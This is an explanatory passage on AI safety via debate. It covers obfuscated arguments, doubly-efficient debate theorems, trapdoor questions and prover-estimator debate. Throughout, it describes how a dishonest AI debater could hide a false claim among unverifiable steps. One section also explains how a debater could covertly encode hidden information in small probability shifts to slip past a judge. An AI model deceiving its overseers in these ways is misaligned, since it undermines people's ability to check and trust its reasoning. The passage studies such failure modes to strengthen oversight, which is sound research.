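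Large errors can disappear in the same way. Suppose the debaters in the prime-counting debate can count exactly only in short intervals and have to estimate in longer ones. For one long interval, both happen to know the true count, and Alice overstates it by 1,000. She estimates the count in each half and adds about 500 to each estimate. Bob can't count either half exactly, so he has to pick one without knowing where the mistake is. In the next round, Alice splits that half and overstates the count in each part by about 250, and after ten rounds the excess is about one. If the intervals are still too long to count by then, further splitting will probably lead Bob to a short interval where her figure is correct. Barnes and colleagues' rule of thumb is that each random choice leaves out half of the remaining errors, so Bob will probably find none if the number of rounds is much greater than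 the base-2 logarithm of the number of errors.

Barnes and Christiano expected real debaters to have limited computation. They hoped that AI systems would have compact ways of representing problems that are exponentially large when written out for humans, and that debate would let the systems unpack only the parts in dispute. They later came to see this as too optimistic. They concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. In MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may flip coins, one party supplies a complete proof of polynomial length and the judge checks it with a small chance of error. Debate between limited debaters therefore gives the judge little more than a single AI could offer by writing out a whole argument to be checked. That is far short of PSPACE, let alone the NEXP that cross-examination had seemed to offer.

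### How common are they?

Barnes and Christiano did not think that the factoring example would defeat a debate. Bob's case consists of a primality test and a proof that the test works. He could explain to the judge that errors in a proof like that are much easier to find than the factors of x, so the absence of any known error is good evidence for his argument and almost none for Alice's. They were more worried about arguments where the honest debater can't make this comparison.

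The researchers looked for signs that distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. An obfuscated argument usually differs from the reasoning that led the debater to the answer, but so do many honest arguments, because experts rely on concepts and instincts that a layperson can't check. An expert may be right to feel 90% confident and still be unable to write an argument that justifies that confidence to a layperson at every step. Obfuscated arguments are also long and easily upset by a single error, but so were the honest arguments about physics. Two of them had about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument was written out. At the final claims, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points (roughly 100% against 96%), and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

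This evidence shows that the problem can occur outside cryptography, but gives little indication of how often. It consists of worked examples from a small group of people working on a few physics puzzles. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically". The honest debaters may also have chosen fragile arguments. A chain of 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, has only a 37% chance of being entirely right. Three independent lines of evidence that are each 90% reliable have only a one in a thousand chance of all being wrong. If honest debaters can usually find arguments that rest on several independent lines of evidence, a vague claim that something must be wrong will do much less damage to their case.

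Another reason for optimism is that obfuscation requires Alice to spread her error thinly over many steps, each of which has to look plausible. This is easy with factors, because nothing about one interval gives a clue to the next. In other subjects, a false claim soon conflicts with other facts. For example, if Alice gives a foreign word the wrong meaning, that meaning has to fit every other sentence containing the word. But an honest Alice could also find it hard to defend a correct translation, because a model that learned a language from a huge amount of text may translate a sentence correctly without having any compact argument for its answer.

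The reader who asked about other experts also suggested that Bob could start a debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano had seen this as the obvious next step, but they feared that Bob's reasons would often be hard to defend. For example, a physicist may distrust an approach because similar ones have turned out messy, and there may be no step-by-step argument for that suspicion.

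Another suggestion is to give Bob more time and see whether the answer changes. Many weak arguments are the best Alice could do in the time she had. If the task is to find the cheapest design for a bridge, she may present a good design as the cheapest while suspecting that more work would find a cheaper one. Bob can then win by searching longer. The judge can run the debate twice, giving Alice more time in one run and Bob more time in the other, and distrust any answer that depends on who had more.

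This works when extra effort brings gradual improvement, but partial work on factoring gives Bob nothing to show the judge. If he used a million GPU-years on RSA-2048, he would have done about a millionth of the work, by the extrapolation above. He would have no factor and no better idea which interval to challenge. Alice would win both runs, and the judge would take the consistent result as a sign that her answer was sound.

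The remaining hope is that gaps this wide occur only in problems with special structure Bob can use against Alice. Factoring is one such problem, because Bob can multiply two primes he has chosen and ask Alice for the factors, which only he knows. Nobody has shown that a similar trick exists for every problem with such a gap.

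## Writing out the whole human-checkable argument

An obfuscated argument protects a dishonest debater only if nobody has to write it out in full. A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that, before the debate, each debater write a detailed argument in terms the judge understands and read the other's. They could then quote short passages from each other's text. If the honest debater quoted a sentence and called it unsupported, the dishonest one would have to reply with the sentences that support it. A full argument for a false conclusion must contain a contradiction or an unsupported sentence, and the honest debater could find it by reading.

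Another participant replied that this works and is "close to how I imagine we'd actually run debate in practice". But the method covers only questions whose arguments are short enough to write down, because the time needed grows in proportion to the argument's length. Debaters that run in polynomial time can settle only problems in MA, not all of PSPACE as originally hoped.

Barnes and Christiano's post also contains an objection to holding such debates at all. With enough computing power to check every step, both debaters could write out their proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human could look for flaws. Someone would still have to make sure that this model reports the real flaws and no others. In a debate, Bob does the checking and a person decides whether the step he objects to is wrong, so he gains nothing by missing errors or inventing them.

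### Why unlimited computing power doesn't help a liar

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved theorems about debates over full arguments in a 2023 paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. Their first two protocols assume that a human always gives the same answer to the same question.

Both debaters start with the same input, x, and the same program, M, which can consult the oracle. In the caffeine example, M is the researcher's list of instructions for the meta-analysis. Alice claims M outputs yes on x, and Bob claims it outputs no. Since nothing is random, M has exactly one correct transcript on x.

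If Alice is lying, she can use unlimited computing power to choose among false transcripts, but each contains a step that breaks M's instructions or misreports a human's answer. Bob can find that step by running M himself. If Bob is lying, Alice's transcript has no wrong step, however long he searches for one. So the honest side only needs enough time to run M for T steps.

In the factoring debate, Alice could choose her own argument. She divided up the possible factors, and her full argument would have had to cover about 10¹⁵⁰ of them. Here the debaters agree on the program beforehand. If it is a primality test, Alice has to show about a thousand squarings, and Bob can repeat them and point to her first mistake. If the program tries every possible factor, T is about 10¹⁵⁰, so the theorem is still true but no honest debater could do the work it requires.

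### Halving a computation of a million steps

The first protocol uses the same halving method as the PSPACE debate, but on a program that both debaters can run in full. Suppose the meta-analysis takes 2²⁰ (1,048,576) steps, and Alice's version goes wrong at step 700,001. In each round, Bob compares Alice's halfway state, which includes everything in memory, with the true state from his own run. If they differ, the mistake is in the first half; if they match, a mistake must come later, because Alice's final output is wrong.

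| Round | Steps in dispute | Alice gives the state after step | Her state is | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1,048,576 | 524,288 | true | the second half |
| 2 | 524,289 to 1,048,576 | 786,432 | false | the first half |
| 3 | 524,289 to 786,432 | 655,360 | true | the second half |
| 4 | 655,361 to 786,432 | 720,896 | false | the first half |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 700,001 to 700,002 | 700,001 | false | the first half |

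After 20 rounds, only step 700,001 is left. The judge checks that Alice's states are valid and runs that one step, asking a human a question if the step calls for one.

The honest debater needs O(T log T) time, meaning at most a constant times T log T. The log T factor comes from tracking a position in the computation, which takes about log₂ T bits, or 20 in this case. The judge needs O(S log T) time to read about log₂ T states, where S is the size of the program's memory. The number of human questions is constant.

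How much this saves depends on S. If the program needs 1,000 bits of memory, the judge reads about 20,000 bits. If it must keep 100,000 bits of text from the studies in memory, the judge reads about two million bits, nearly twice the length of the transcript. The human still answers at most one question, but the judge's mechanical work is no longer small.

### Pointing to one step in a full transcript

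Brown-Cohen and colleagues remove the dependence on memory by adding cross-examination and letting the judge read only selected parts of the debate. In practice, a separate copy of a debater can be the same language model with the earlier messages removed from its context.

In this protocol, Alice writes out all T entries of the transcript. Bob names an entry he says is wrong and lists the earlier entries it depends on. The judge reads only those entries and checks the step. Alice is already committed to the whole transcript, so she can't change an earlier entry to fit the one Bob disputes.

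The debaters still need O(T log T) time, but the judge now needs only O(l log T), where l is the length of a question to the oracle. The bound includes l because a question to a human can depend on all the text the person has to read, whereas an ordinary step depends on a few bits. If Alice has misreported whether a study has a clear flaw, the judge needs only the passage about that study, not the rest of the literature. For a passage of 10,000 bits, roughly a page of unformatted English at eight bits per character, l log₂ T is about 200,000. It would stay below 400,000 even if the transcript were a million times longer.

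Humans answer these questions only during training. When people use the trained system, Alice and Bob still debate, but no human settles their disputes. Users trust Alice's output if Bob doesn't object. Alice therefore has to write out the full argument every time, and Bob has to check it, even if no human ever reads it.

### When human answers are uncertain

People often disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this by giving each question a fixed probability of a yes answer and treating the answers as independent. The program M may also use randomness. This randomness again raises the problem that Alice could choose the random outcomes to suit herself, which Irving and colleagues left open in 2018.

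The solution is to keep Alice from choosing the answers. For each entry in the transcript, the debaters do the following:

1. Alice states the probability that the entry is yes, given the earlier entries that it depends on.
2. Alice gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a copy of Bob, and Bob gets one from a copy of Alice. They add the numbers and subtract 1 if the total is 1 or more.
3. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, she records yes. Otherwise, she records no.
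4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks Alice has broken the rules, for example by giving a wrong probability.

Suppose Alice says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a study. If the two random numbers are 0.62 and 0.55, they add to 1.17, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.17. This is below 0.75, so Alice records that the study has a flaw and excludes it. The fractional part is uniformly random as long as at least one of the two numbers is uniformly random and independent of the other, so a dishonest debater can't bias the result.

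If Bob stops the debate here, he is disputing the 75%, because Alice did not control the outcome of the draw. The judge puts the question to many human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry in the transcript decides who wins.

"Close enough" is necessary because the debaters and the judge can only estimate the probabilities, but it lets a dishonest Alice shift each one slightly in her favour. In a computation of T steps, errors of around 1/T per step are far too small for anyone to detect, but together they can greatly change the probability of the final answer.

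### How much small errors can matter

The theorem therefore needs a limit on how sensitive the program is. A program is *K-Lipschitz* if changing the probabilities of the human answers by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ. For instance, if K is 5 and no human probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer changes by less than five points. Every program with T steps is K-Lipschitz for some K proportional to T, but the protocol is useful only if K is much smaller than T.

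Brown-Cohen and colleagues open their paper with the example of an AI system drafting a law or contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses, and the program asks one rater about each and approves the contract only if every answer is yes. If raters are certain to accept every clause, the contract always passes. If the chance of acceptance falls by a tenth of a percentage point, to 99.9% for each clause, the contract passes only 37% of the time. K is about 1,000 for this program.

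Different instructions can lower K. Suppose the program asks 101 raters about each clause and follows the majority, and nine out of ten people would accept each clause. The contract then passes almost every time, and would still pass almost every time if support fell to 75%. K is only about 4, although the full procedure now involves 101,000 human answers. Whoever writes the instructions therefore has some control over whether debate can check the result with little work.

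Given K, the protocol keeps Alice's undetected errors in the human probabilities below 1/(150K) with high probability, so their combined effect on the final answer is less than 1/150. If the program gives the right answer more than two thirds of the time, the honest side wins the debate with probability at least three fifths, after allowing for unlucky sampling. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority verdict reduces the chance of a wrong result to about 2%.

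Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalised this theorem in Lean 4, software that checks proofs mechanically. The formal version differs slightly from the paper's in that it uses outside randomness, instead of having the debaters generate it together, and has different constants.

The judge needs O(K²) human answers because the allowed error shrinks in proportion to 1/K, and estimating a proportion twice as precisely takes four times as many answers. Asking humans about every step would take up to T answers, so debate saves human effort only if K² is much smaller than T. A simple majority vote can fail to meet this condition. If 1,001 raters are almost evenly split, K is about 25, so K² is about 625, which is not much smaller than 1,001.

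The constant is also very large. The paper's formula requires 192 × (150K)² × ln 100 answers. For K = 1, about 20 million people would have to answer a single disputed question so that the judge could test Alice's probability to within a sixth of a percentage point. A sharper textbook inequality would cut this to about 3.3 million. The number doesn't grow with T, as the theorem states, but debate would save human answers only if the argument contained millions of human questions. By comparison, a poll that is accurate to within five percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 385 answers.

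The honest debaters need O(K²T log T) time because they estimate the probability at each step by repeatedly predicting what a human would say. With K = 1 and 2²⁰ steps, the formula gives about 80 million predictions for each human question. A language model that could output an accurate probability directly would avoid most of this work.

The allowed error can cause harm even when the verdict is right. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* considers a debater that passes on information unrelated to the question. It can encode this information by shifting its probabilities slightly up or down within the limit. Each shift reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds and the square of the size of the shifts. The paper proposes that Bob look for persistent deviations across a sliding window of rounds, as well as checking each round separately. This reduces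 how much information can be hidden but gives the judge more work, and it doesn't guarantee that the transcript contains no hidden information.

### When Alice has to find the solution

So far, the researcher has given Alice the instructions for the meta-analysis. The researcher might instead ask only whether caffeine helps college students learn, and leave Alice to devise a plan, justify it and carry it out.

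Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle this by having Alice first state a *witness*, here the plan and its step-by-step justification. The program M now checks that every step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, and then executes the plan. Alice and Bob debate whether M accepts the witness, using the full-transcript protocol if human answers are certain and the one with joint random numbers if they are not. Bob could object that the plan leaves out an important database, that a justification doesn't support its step, or that Alice later broke her own rule about which studies to include.

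If no valid plan exists, every plan Alice offers will fail the check, and Bob can show where. If one exists, an honest Alice can win, but the theorem assumes she has already found it. The time limit covers only the work of defending the plan, so when finding a solution is much harder than checking it, the limit may leave out most of the work.

When answers are uncertain, this version covers problems in MA where the program that checks the witness isn't too sensitive to small changes in human judgement. That matches the estimate in the comment thread, apart from the added access to human judgement and the limit on sensitivity. Under the 2018 debate, Alice in the holiday example could claim that Alaska was the best destination and wait for Bob to name a better one. With a full written argument, she has to rule out every other destination, so the argument's length depends on the number of destinations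 unless she can find a general reason why none is better.

### Hiring competing servers

Computer scientists had already studied a similar problem in cloud computing, where a customer pays for a computation but lacks the computing power to repeat it. *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) proposed giving the same job to two or more servers. In this model, called *refereed delegation*, the customer gets the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest, even without knowing which one.

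*Verde* (2025) applies this model to machine-learning programs. If two servers return different results, a referee finds the first step where their records diverge, which at least one server must have done wrongly, and reruns only that step. This is essentially the halving debate, with Bob's record used to locate Alice's first mistake. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes Quin, a prototype for ordinary Windows programs, and reports that it was efficient for both the servers and the customer in tests on commercial cloud servers.

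According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), these protocols are simpler and much more efficient than those for checking a single untrusted server. But they are designed for fully specified computations that involve no chance and whose inputs the customer can read in full. The caffeine meta-analysis isn't fully specified, because no program defines what counts as a clear flaw. Doubly-efficient debate extends the approach by letting the disputed step be a question for a person and allowing for disagreement among the people who answer.

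The reason to expect an honest participant also differs between the two settings. A customer can hire servers from rival companies and hope that they won't collude. AI debaters are often copies of the same model, so developers have to rely on training to make Bob expose Alice's errors.

A *doubly-efficient interactive proof* needs only one server, called the prover, which does a feasible amount of work to convince a much faster verifier. The best general method that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite is by Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum. For a program that runs for T steps with S bits of memory, its verifier needs about S² steps times some power of log T, while the judge in the halving debate needs only about S log T. With 1,000 bits of memory and 2²⁰ steps, the verifier needs at least a million steps and the judge about 20,000, ignoring constants. In 2023, it was an open question whether a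 single prover could match the debate's dependence on S.

The single-prover method is also much more complicated, and it needs the program's full code, so it can't handle a program that consults a black box such as human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends such proofs to some computations that do consult one. The advantage of a single prover is that it doesn't require assuming an honest opponent is present.

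### The limits that the paper acknowledges

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their model may assume the debaters know too much about human judgement, because it lets them consult the judge's oracle as often as they like. In the version with uncertain answers, the proof requires an honest Alice to give probabilities within about a twelfth of a percentage point of the truth when K = 1. A real model that predicted 75% when the true figure was 72% could lose despite being honest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether debate can work if the debaters' oracle is only approximately correct.

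Human judges can also be wrong. The protocol can cope with random disagreement, but not with a mistake that most people share. If raters tend to overlook a particular statistical error, an honest Alice has to predict that they will overlook it, and the meta-analysis will include flawed studies. When presenting the work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such bias as one of two open theoretical problems, because debaters could learn to exploit questions that people systematically get wrong. The paper suggests studying oracles that err on a limited or random set of questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops the assumption that human judgements define what is correct. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly, and both rates have to be supplied for each application.

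The other open problem in the presentation is obfuscated arguments. The theorems avoid them by covering only computations that a human could verify by reading a transcript of polynomial length. A very capable AI system might reach a correct answer in polynomial time by a method that has no such transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether there is a model between theirs and the 2018 one, in which the honest debater always has an efficient strategy even when the whole argument can't be written out for a human.

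## When the human-checkable argument is too long to write

Under the 2023 protocols, the honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to T, the length of the human-checkable argument. T can be enormous even when it is polynomial in the length of the question. If T is 10³⁰, a machine that writes a billion billion steps a second needs about 30,000 years to finish the argument.

The AI system that found the answer may have needed far fewer steps because, like a human expert, it can rely on concepts that a layperson lacks. If it learned such concepts in training, it can have an *AI-checkable argument* of length t, in which an AI can check every step but a person can't. The 2023 guarantee is of little use when T is vastly larger than t, because Alice has to write out T steps to defend an answer that took her only t steps to find.

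### How much longer the human version can be

In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (June 2024), Brown-Cohen and Irving first consider a stronger complaint, that some AI reasoning has no human-checkable version at all. They answer it with the *extended Church–Turing thesis*, the hypothesis that a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and whatever the AI does are both computations, so if the thesis holds, the human way of doing something is at most polynomially longer than the AI's way. This means T is at most about tᶜ for some constant c.

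They then concede that a weaker complaint still stands, because the exponent c could be 100. A ten-step AI-checkable argument might then need 10¹⁰⁰ human-checkable steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Their example is a problem where T is about the size of a language model's entire training dataset, but the model has learned a shortcut that takes only T^(1/100) steps.

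Those figures can't both be realistic. The hundredth root of ten trillion, a plausible number of words for a training dataset, is about 1.35, and no interesting argument has only one or two steps. But the gap is still large with a much smaller exponent. If the shortcut took T^(1/4) steps, the model would need about 1,800 steps and Alice would have to write ten trillion. Brown-Cohen and Irving don't estimate the exponent for any real task, so the size of the gap in practice is an open empirical question.

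The Church–Turing thesis also doesn't guarantee that the longer version would prove the answer correct. A person could in principle follow a neural network's arithmetic one multiplication at a time, but this would show only that the network outputs "yes", not that "yes" is correct. Barnes and Christiano's working hypothesis was that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step and by generalising from data. Debate checks the first kind of knowledge. They thought that for much of what a model knows, there is probably some long argument whose individual steps a person could understand, but the thesis doesn't guarantee that one exists.

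### A second oracle for what the AI knows

Brown-Cohen and Irving study the gap between t and T by adding a second black box, the AI oracle, to the 2023 model. The human-judgement oracle answers as a person would, and the AI oracle answers from the debaters' learned shortcuts. Both can now reply "I don't know" as well as yes or no. The AI oracle can answer every question that the human-judgement oracle can, and some others.

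The model assumes that a program consulting only the human oracle can reproduce any answer from the AI oracle, though this may take many steps. A *cost function* gives the number of steps needed for a question of a given length. Without this assumption, a judge who can consult only humans could not use the AI oracle's answers. The assumption rules out knowledge that has no human-understandable justification of any length.

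Suppose Alice's AI-checkable argument has 1,000 steps, each of which is a question to the AI oracle, and that working out each answer in human terms takes another 1,000 steps. The full human-checkable argument then has a million steps. A debate with two levels appears to avoid writing most of them:

1. Alice writes out the 1,000-step argument, with her answer to each question.
2. Bob picks an answer that he says is wrong.
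3. Alice writes out the 1,000 human-checkable steps behind that one answer.
4. Bob picks a step among those.
5. The judge checks that step, asking a human at most one question.

Alice has written 2,000 steps instead of a million. In general she writes 2t steps instead of t².

### What more levels would save

The same idea extends to a chain of AI oracles, each more capable than the last, with the human oracle at the bottom. A program can reproduce each AI oracle's answer in t steps by consulting the oracle one level down. For instance, a judgement that a medical trial is sound might depend on judgements about its statistics, which depend on simpler judgements about particular calculations, and eventually on something a layperson can check.

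At each level of the debate, Alice writes t steps and Bob picks one to expand. With k levels, she writes k·t steps. Writing out everything means expanding all t steps at the first level into t steps each, then expanding all of those, which gives tᵏ steps in the end. For t = 1,000, the numbers are:

| Levels (k) | Steps Alice writes in the debate (k·t) | Steps in the full argument (tᵏ) |
|---|---|---|
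| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 10⁶ |
| 4 | 4,000 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10³⁰ |
| 100 | 100,000 | 10³⁰⁰ |

The last row corresponds to a shortcut of T^(1/100) steps. Even there, Alice would only have to write 100,000 steps, which a language model could easily do.

Honest Bob would have just as little work to do, as long as the oracles answer correctly. He would put each of Alice's t questions to the AI oracle himself and pick the one where her answer differed from the oracle's. Over k levels, this also takes about k·t steps.

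### Questions that neither debater can answer

The scheme fails even with two levels, because Alice can build her argument from questions to which the AI oracle replies "I don't know". She writes yes or no next to each one anyway. In the worst case, exactly one of her answers is false, and neither debater can tell which. The claims about intervals in the factoring debate are questions of this kind. The problem doesn't arise in the 2023 model, where the human oracle always answers yes or no, so Bob can check every entry.

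Bob knows that Alice is guessing, but the judge can't confirm it, because a guess looks the same written down as an answer that Alice knows. The judge can't ask the AI oracle either, since the purpose of the debate is to find out whether to trust answers of that kind.

To be sure of finding the false answer, Bob has to expand all t answers at t steps each, which brings the total back to t² steps. If Alice does the same at all four levels of a debate with t = 1,000, Bob has 10¹² endpoints to search. If he picks at random instead, he reaches the false one about once in 10¹² debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe in their 2026 paper that training would then have to run about that many debates before Bob first caught the flaw.

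### Planting questions with known answers

Brown-Cohen and Irving explored a remedy in which Bob exposes the guessing directly, as an examiner might test a student suspected of bluffing by setting a similar question from the same topic. Bob would use a *trapdoor* question, which is hard for everyone else but which he can answer because he built it around a secret.

Planting a question works only if Bob can produce one of the relevant kind, together with a secret that lets him answer it, and Alice cannot tell it from the questions that come up in the debate. If she could, she could admit ignorance on the planted question and keep bluffing on the rest.

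Each time Alice writes out an argument, Bob can either dispute one of her steps, as before, or put a planted question to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy gets it wrong, Bob may continue the debate on that question, whose answer he knows. If the copy gets it right, he has to dispute a step in Alice's own argument. This last rule protects an honest Alice, because if she can answer the questions in her argument, she should be able to answer similar ones from Bob.

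In the factoring debate, Alice claims that a composite number x has no factor in any of her intervals. Bob multiplies two large primes, p′ and q′, to get a new number, y. He asks a copy of Alice whether y has a factor in some interval that contains p′. If the copy answers as Alice has been answering, it says no. Bob then moves the debate to y and keeps picking the interval that contains p′ until only p′ is left. The judge then divides y by p′, and Bob wins without having factored x.

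Bob has to choose his primes the same way as whoever produced x. If the primes behind x were random 300-digit numbers and Bob chose two that were close together, Alice could recognise y as the number he made, because a number with two nearly equal factors is easy to factor.

Readers of the post found weaknesses even in this example. One asked why the copy couldn't just say "I don't know". Another concern was that Alice might know the factors of x. A fresh copy would notice that it doesn't know the factors of y, and could behave differently for that reason alone. The reply was that if Alice keeps saying "I don't know" to similar questions, that should count as evidence that she can't answer the original one either. Proving anything from this would require a theorem linking the difficulty of the two sets of questions, and Brown-Cohen and Irving did not know how to state the required similarity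 in a useful form. They said they already had a different protocol with better properties, and published prover-estimator debate in 2025.

### Where planting fails

Bob cannot plant an answer in some hard questions. One example uses a cryptographic hash function that turns 2n bits into n bits. Given a random n-bit string x, the problem is to find another n-bit string w such that hashing x and w together gives a fixed result, such as all zeros. Cryptocurrency miners solve an easier version, in which only some of the output bits have to be zero.

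There are 2ⁿ possible choices of w, and each has a one in 2ⁿ chance of working, so a solution exists for about 63% of random strings x. Anyone can check a proposed w with a single hash. But to plant a question whose answer he knows, Bob needs a pair, x and w, that hashes to all zeros. If the hash function is good, finding even one such pair is infeasible, and no easier for Bob than answering a question is for Alice.

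A small change to the puzzle makes planting easy. Suppose the question gives both x and a target y, and asks for a w such that x and w hash to y. Bob can pick x and w at random, compute the hash, and use the result as y. Without w, nobody can feasibly tell his question from one with a random target.

The difference seems to be that Bob can now choose the output after choosing the answer. Many standard hard problems allow something similar. *Satisfiability* asks for true-or-false values of variables that satisfy every clause of a logical formula. Bob can pick the values first, then decide which variables to negate in each clause so that his values satisfy it. In the *planted clique* problem, he chooses a group of nodes in a random network and adds any missing links between them. In general, though, it is unclear how Bob should choose his secrets so that the resulting questions resemble the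 real ones.

Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore considered restricting debate to collections of problems where planting is always possible. Many questions have the form "does some w pass this test?" One could require that each such question be as likely to come up, within a polynomial factor, as the question with the opposite test. Bob could then pick any test and any w, and run the test. If w passed, he would ask whether anything passes, and if w failed, he would ask whether anything fails. Either way, he would know the answer was yes because he already had an example.

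Route-finding shows why this requirement is unreasonable. Suppose the question is whether a road network has a route between two towns that is at most 100 kilometres long and never visits the same place twice. Any navigation program can answer this quickly. The opposite test is to find a route longer than 100 kilometres that never visits the same place twice. This is the *longest path* problem, which is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. An honest debater that was perfectly competent at finding short routes could fail this test, so the requirement would preserve soundness but sacrifice completeness.

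These examples show that trapdoor questions can't be relied on everywhere. They may still work for some useful subjects, but nobody has a clear description of which ones. Brown-Cohen and Irving suggested that the range of problems in a model's training data might help to define those subjects. They also asked for an example of a problem that splits naturally into hard parts for which no one can plant answers, because the hash puzzle is an artificial case.

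### Research projects and large code changes

Without a way to make recursion safe, Alice has to write everything out. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The request might include little more than a question and some data sources. The agent has to make many decisions with several plausible options and follow unwritten rules. For example, it shouldn't calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then report the most surprising one as if that had been the plan all along.

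This rule alone would make the written argument much longer than the paper. With 200 subgroups and the usual 5% significance threshold, about ten would show an effect by chance even if none existed. To show that the result isn't one of these, Alice has to account for every analysis she ran, including those she left out of the paper. She then has to do the same for every other unwritten rule a reviewer might bring up.

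The evidence for each claim must also be sound. In Li and colleagues' example, the agent justifies a statistical assumption by saying that most published papers in the area support it. But a paper should count only if it is correct, and its correctness is another claim that needs evidence. If every claim rests on 99 others, four levels of claims lead to about 96 million endpoints, and six levels to about 940 billion. The 2023 protocol could settle a dispute over all of them with one human question, but the debaters would still need time proportional to the number of endpoints, which Li and colleagues call "infeasible in most cases".

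The full argument can be polynomial in length and still be too long to write. The number of levels in such debates typically grows with the logarithm of the question's length, n, which keeps the number of endpoints below a fixed power of n. For a question of 1,000 bits, log₂ n is about ten, and ten levels with 99 claims each give about 9 × 10¹⁹ endpoints.

A large code change has the same problem, because many objections concern how its parts interact. If a pull request touches 500 functions, there are 124,750 pairs that might conflict and more than 20 million groups of three. Most of these don't interact, but the documentation has to give the judge some reason to believe that. The code review at the start depended on the production version of one library. If Alice had to write her whole defence beforehand, she would need to establish the production version of every library, because she couldn't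 know which one Bob would ask about.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this "a significant sacrifice" compared with recursive debate, where Alice explains only what Bob disputes. Some parts of these projects don't require it. To show that a regression in the paper matches what the code computes from the data, Alice needs a record hardly longer than the computation, so T is close to t and the 2023 protocol works well. The difficulty is greatest where the agent relied on learned judgement, as in deciding that a dataset was suitable or that a design would be easy to maintain.

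Barnes and Christiano had reached a similar view in 2020. They thought debate might verify arguments too large for a person to understand unaided, but that those arguments might still have to be small compared with the computation used in training. They believed that many important decisions have no argument small enough or robust enough to check this way. For those decisions, they thought researchers could either look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find the flaws, or find grounds for trusting what a model has learned from its data without debating each conclusion.

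## Having the opponent estimate probabilities instead of finding the flaw

In earlier forms of recursive debate, Bob can defeat a false argument only by picking the subclaim that contains the flaw. In *prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and Irving presented in 2025, Bob is the estimator and only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice, the prover, chooses where the debate goes next and earns points by showing that Bob's estimates are wrong. If she has hidden a flaw where nobody can find it, she can't use it to show that his estimates are wrong.

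### The rules and a small example

Alice first answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice then has a chance of receiving a small opening payment, equal to the probability that Bob's estimate gives to her answer. Each round deals with one claim that Bob has already given an estimate for:

1. Alice says whether that estimate is too low, too high or about right. She also splits the claim into subclaims, whose answers combine by an agreed rule, such as "true if most of them are true".
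2. Bob estimates the probability of each subclaim. He can also say how they are related, for example that exactly one of them is false.
3. A random draw from Bob's estimates labels every subclaim true or false, and the rule turns the labels into a verdict on the claim.
4. If Alice said "too low", her payoff is the round's weight times (v − p), where p is Bob's earlier estimate and v is 1 if the verdict is "true" and 0 if it is "false". If she said "too high", it is the weight times (p − v). If she said "about right", it is zero. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.
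5. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round.

The weight grows by a fixed factor each round. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw. A copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate gives the human the evidence, so Alice can't tailor it to the dispute.

The code review turned on which version of a library the production environment runs. Suppose Alice says it is version 3, which is true, and Bob puts the probability at 10%. The opening payment is 0.01 points, the first round has a weight of 1, and the last has a weight of 100. Alice says that 10% is too low and offers three pieces of evidence: the deployment log, the wording of the error messages and the sizes of the installed files. The claim counts as true if at least two of the three support it, and in fact all three do. Bob now has to estimate each one. If he treats them as independent, his options include these:

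| Bob's estimate for each piece of evidence | Probability this implies for the claim | Alice's average payoff in the first round | Alice's payoff in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | −0.10 | 100 |
| 20% | 10.4% | 0.004 | 80 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 0 |

If Bob gives the lowest estimates, he wins 0.1 points and then loses 100. If he gives accurate ones, he contradicts his initial estimate of 10% and loses 0.9 points. His best choice would have been to say 100% at the start, because Alice would then have called his estimate about right and earned only the opening 0.01 points.

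### What an honest Alice needs

The same reasoning gives completeness in longer debates. In each round, an honest Alice picks the subclaim where Bob's estimate is furthest from the truth. If Bob started with a bad estimate, he can keep giving bad ones until a human exposes him, or he can switch to good ones that don't fit what he said before. Either way, Alice gains more in the round where this happens than she could have lost in all the earlier rounds, because the weights grow so quickly.

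To escape, Bob would have to move back to the truth in steps too small for him to lose much, but the three pieces of evidence leave him little room to do this. If the claim has only a 10% chance of being true, at most one piece of evidence can hold up in the other 90% of cases. Even if Bob says that all three hold up whenever the claim is true and exactly one does whenever it is false, his estimates average only 40%, so at least one of them is at least 60 points too low.

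Bob can mislead far more easily when an argument has 1,000 steps that all have to be correct. He can say that the conclusion is certainly false because exactly one step is wrong, but that he doesn't know which, so he gives each step a 99.9% chance of being right. If the argument is sound, he is completely wrong about the conclusion but only a tenth of a percentage point off on each step.

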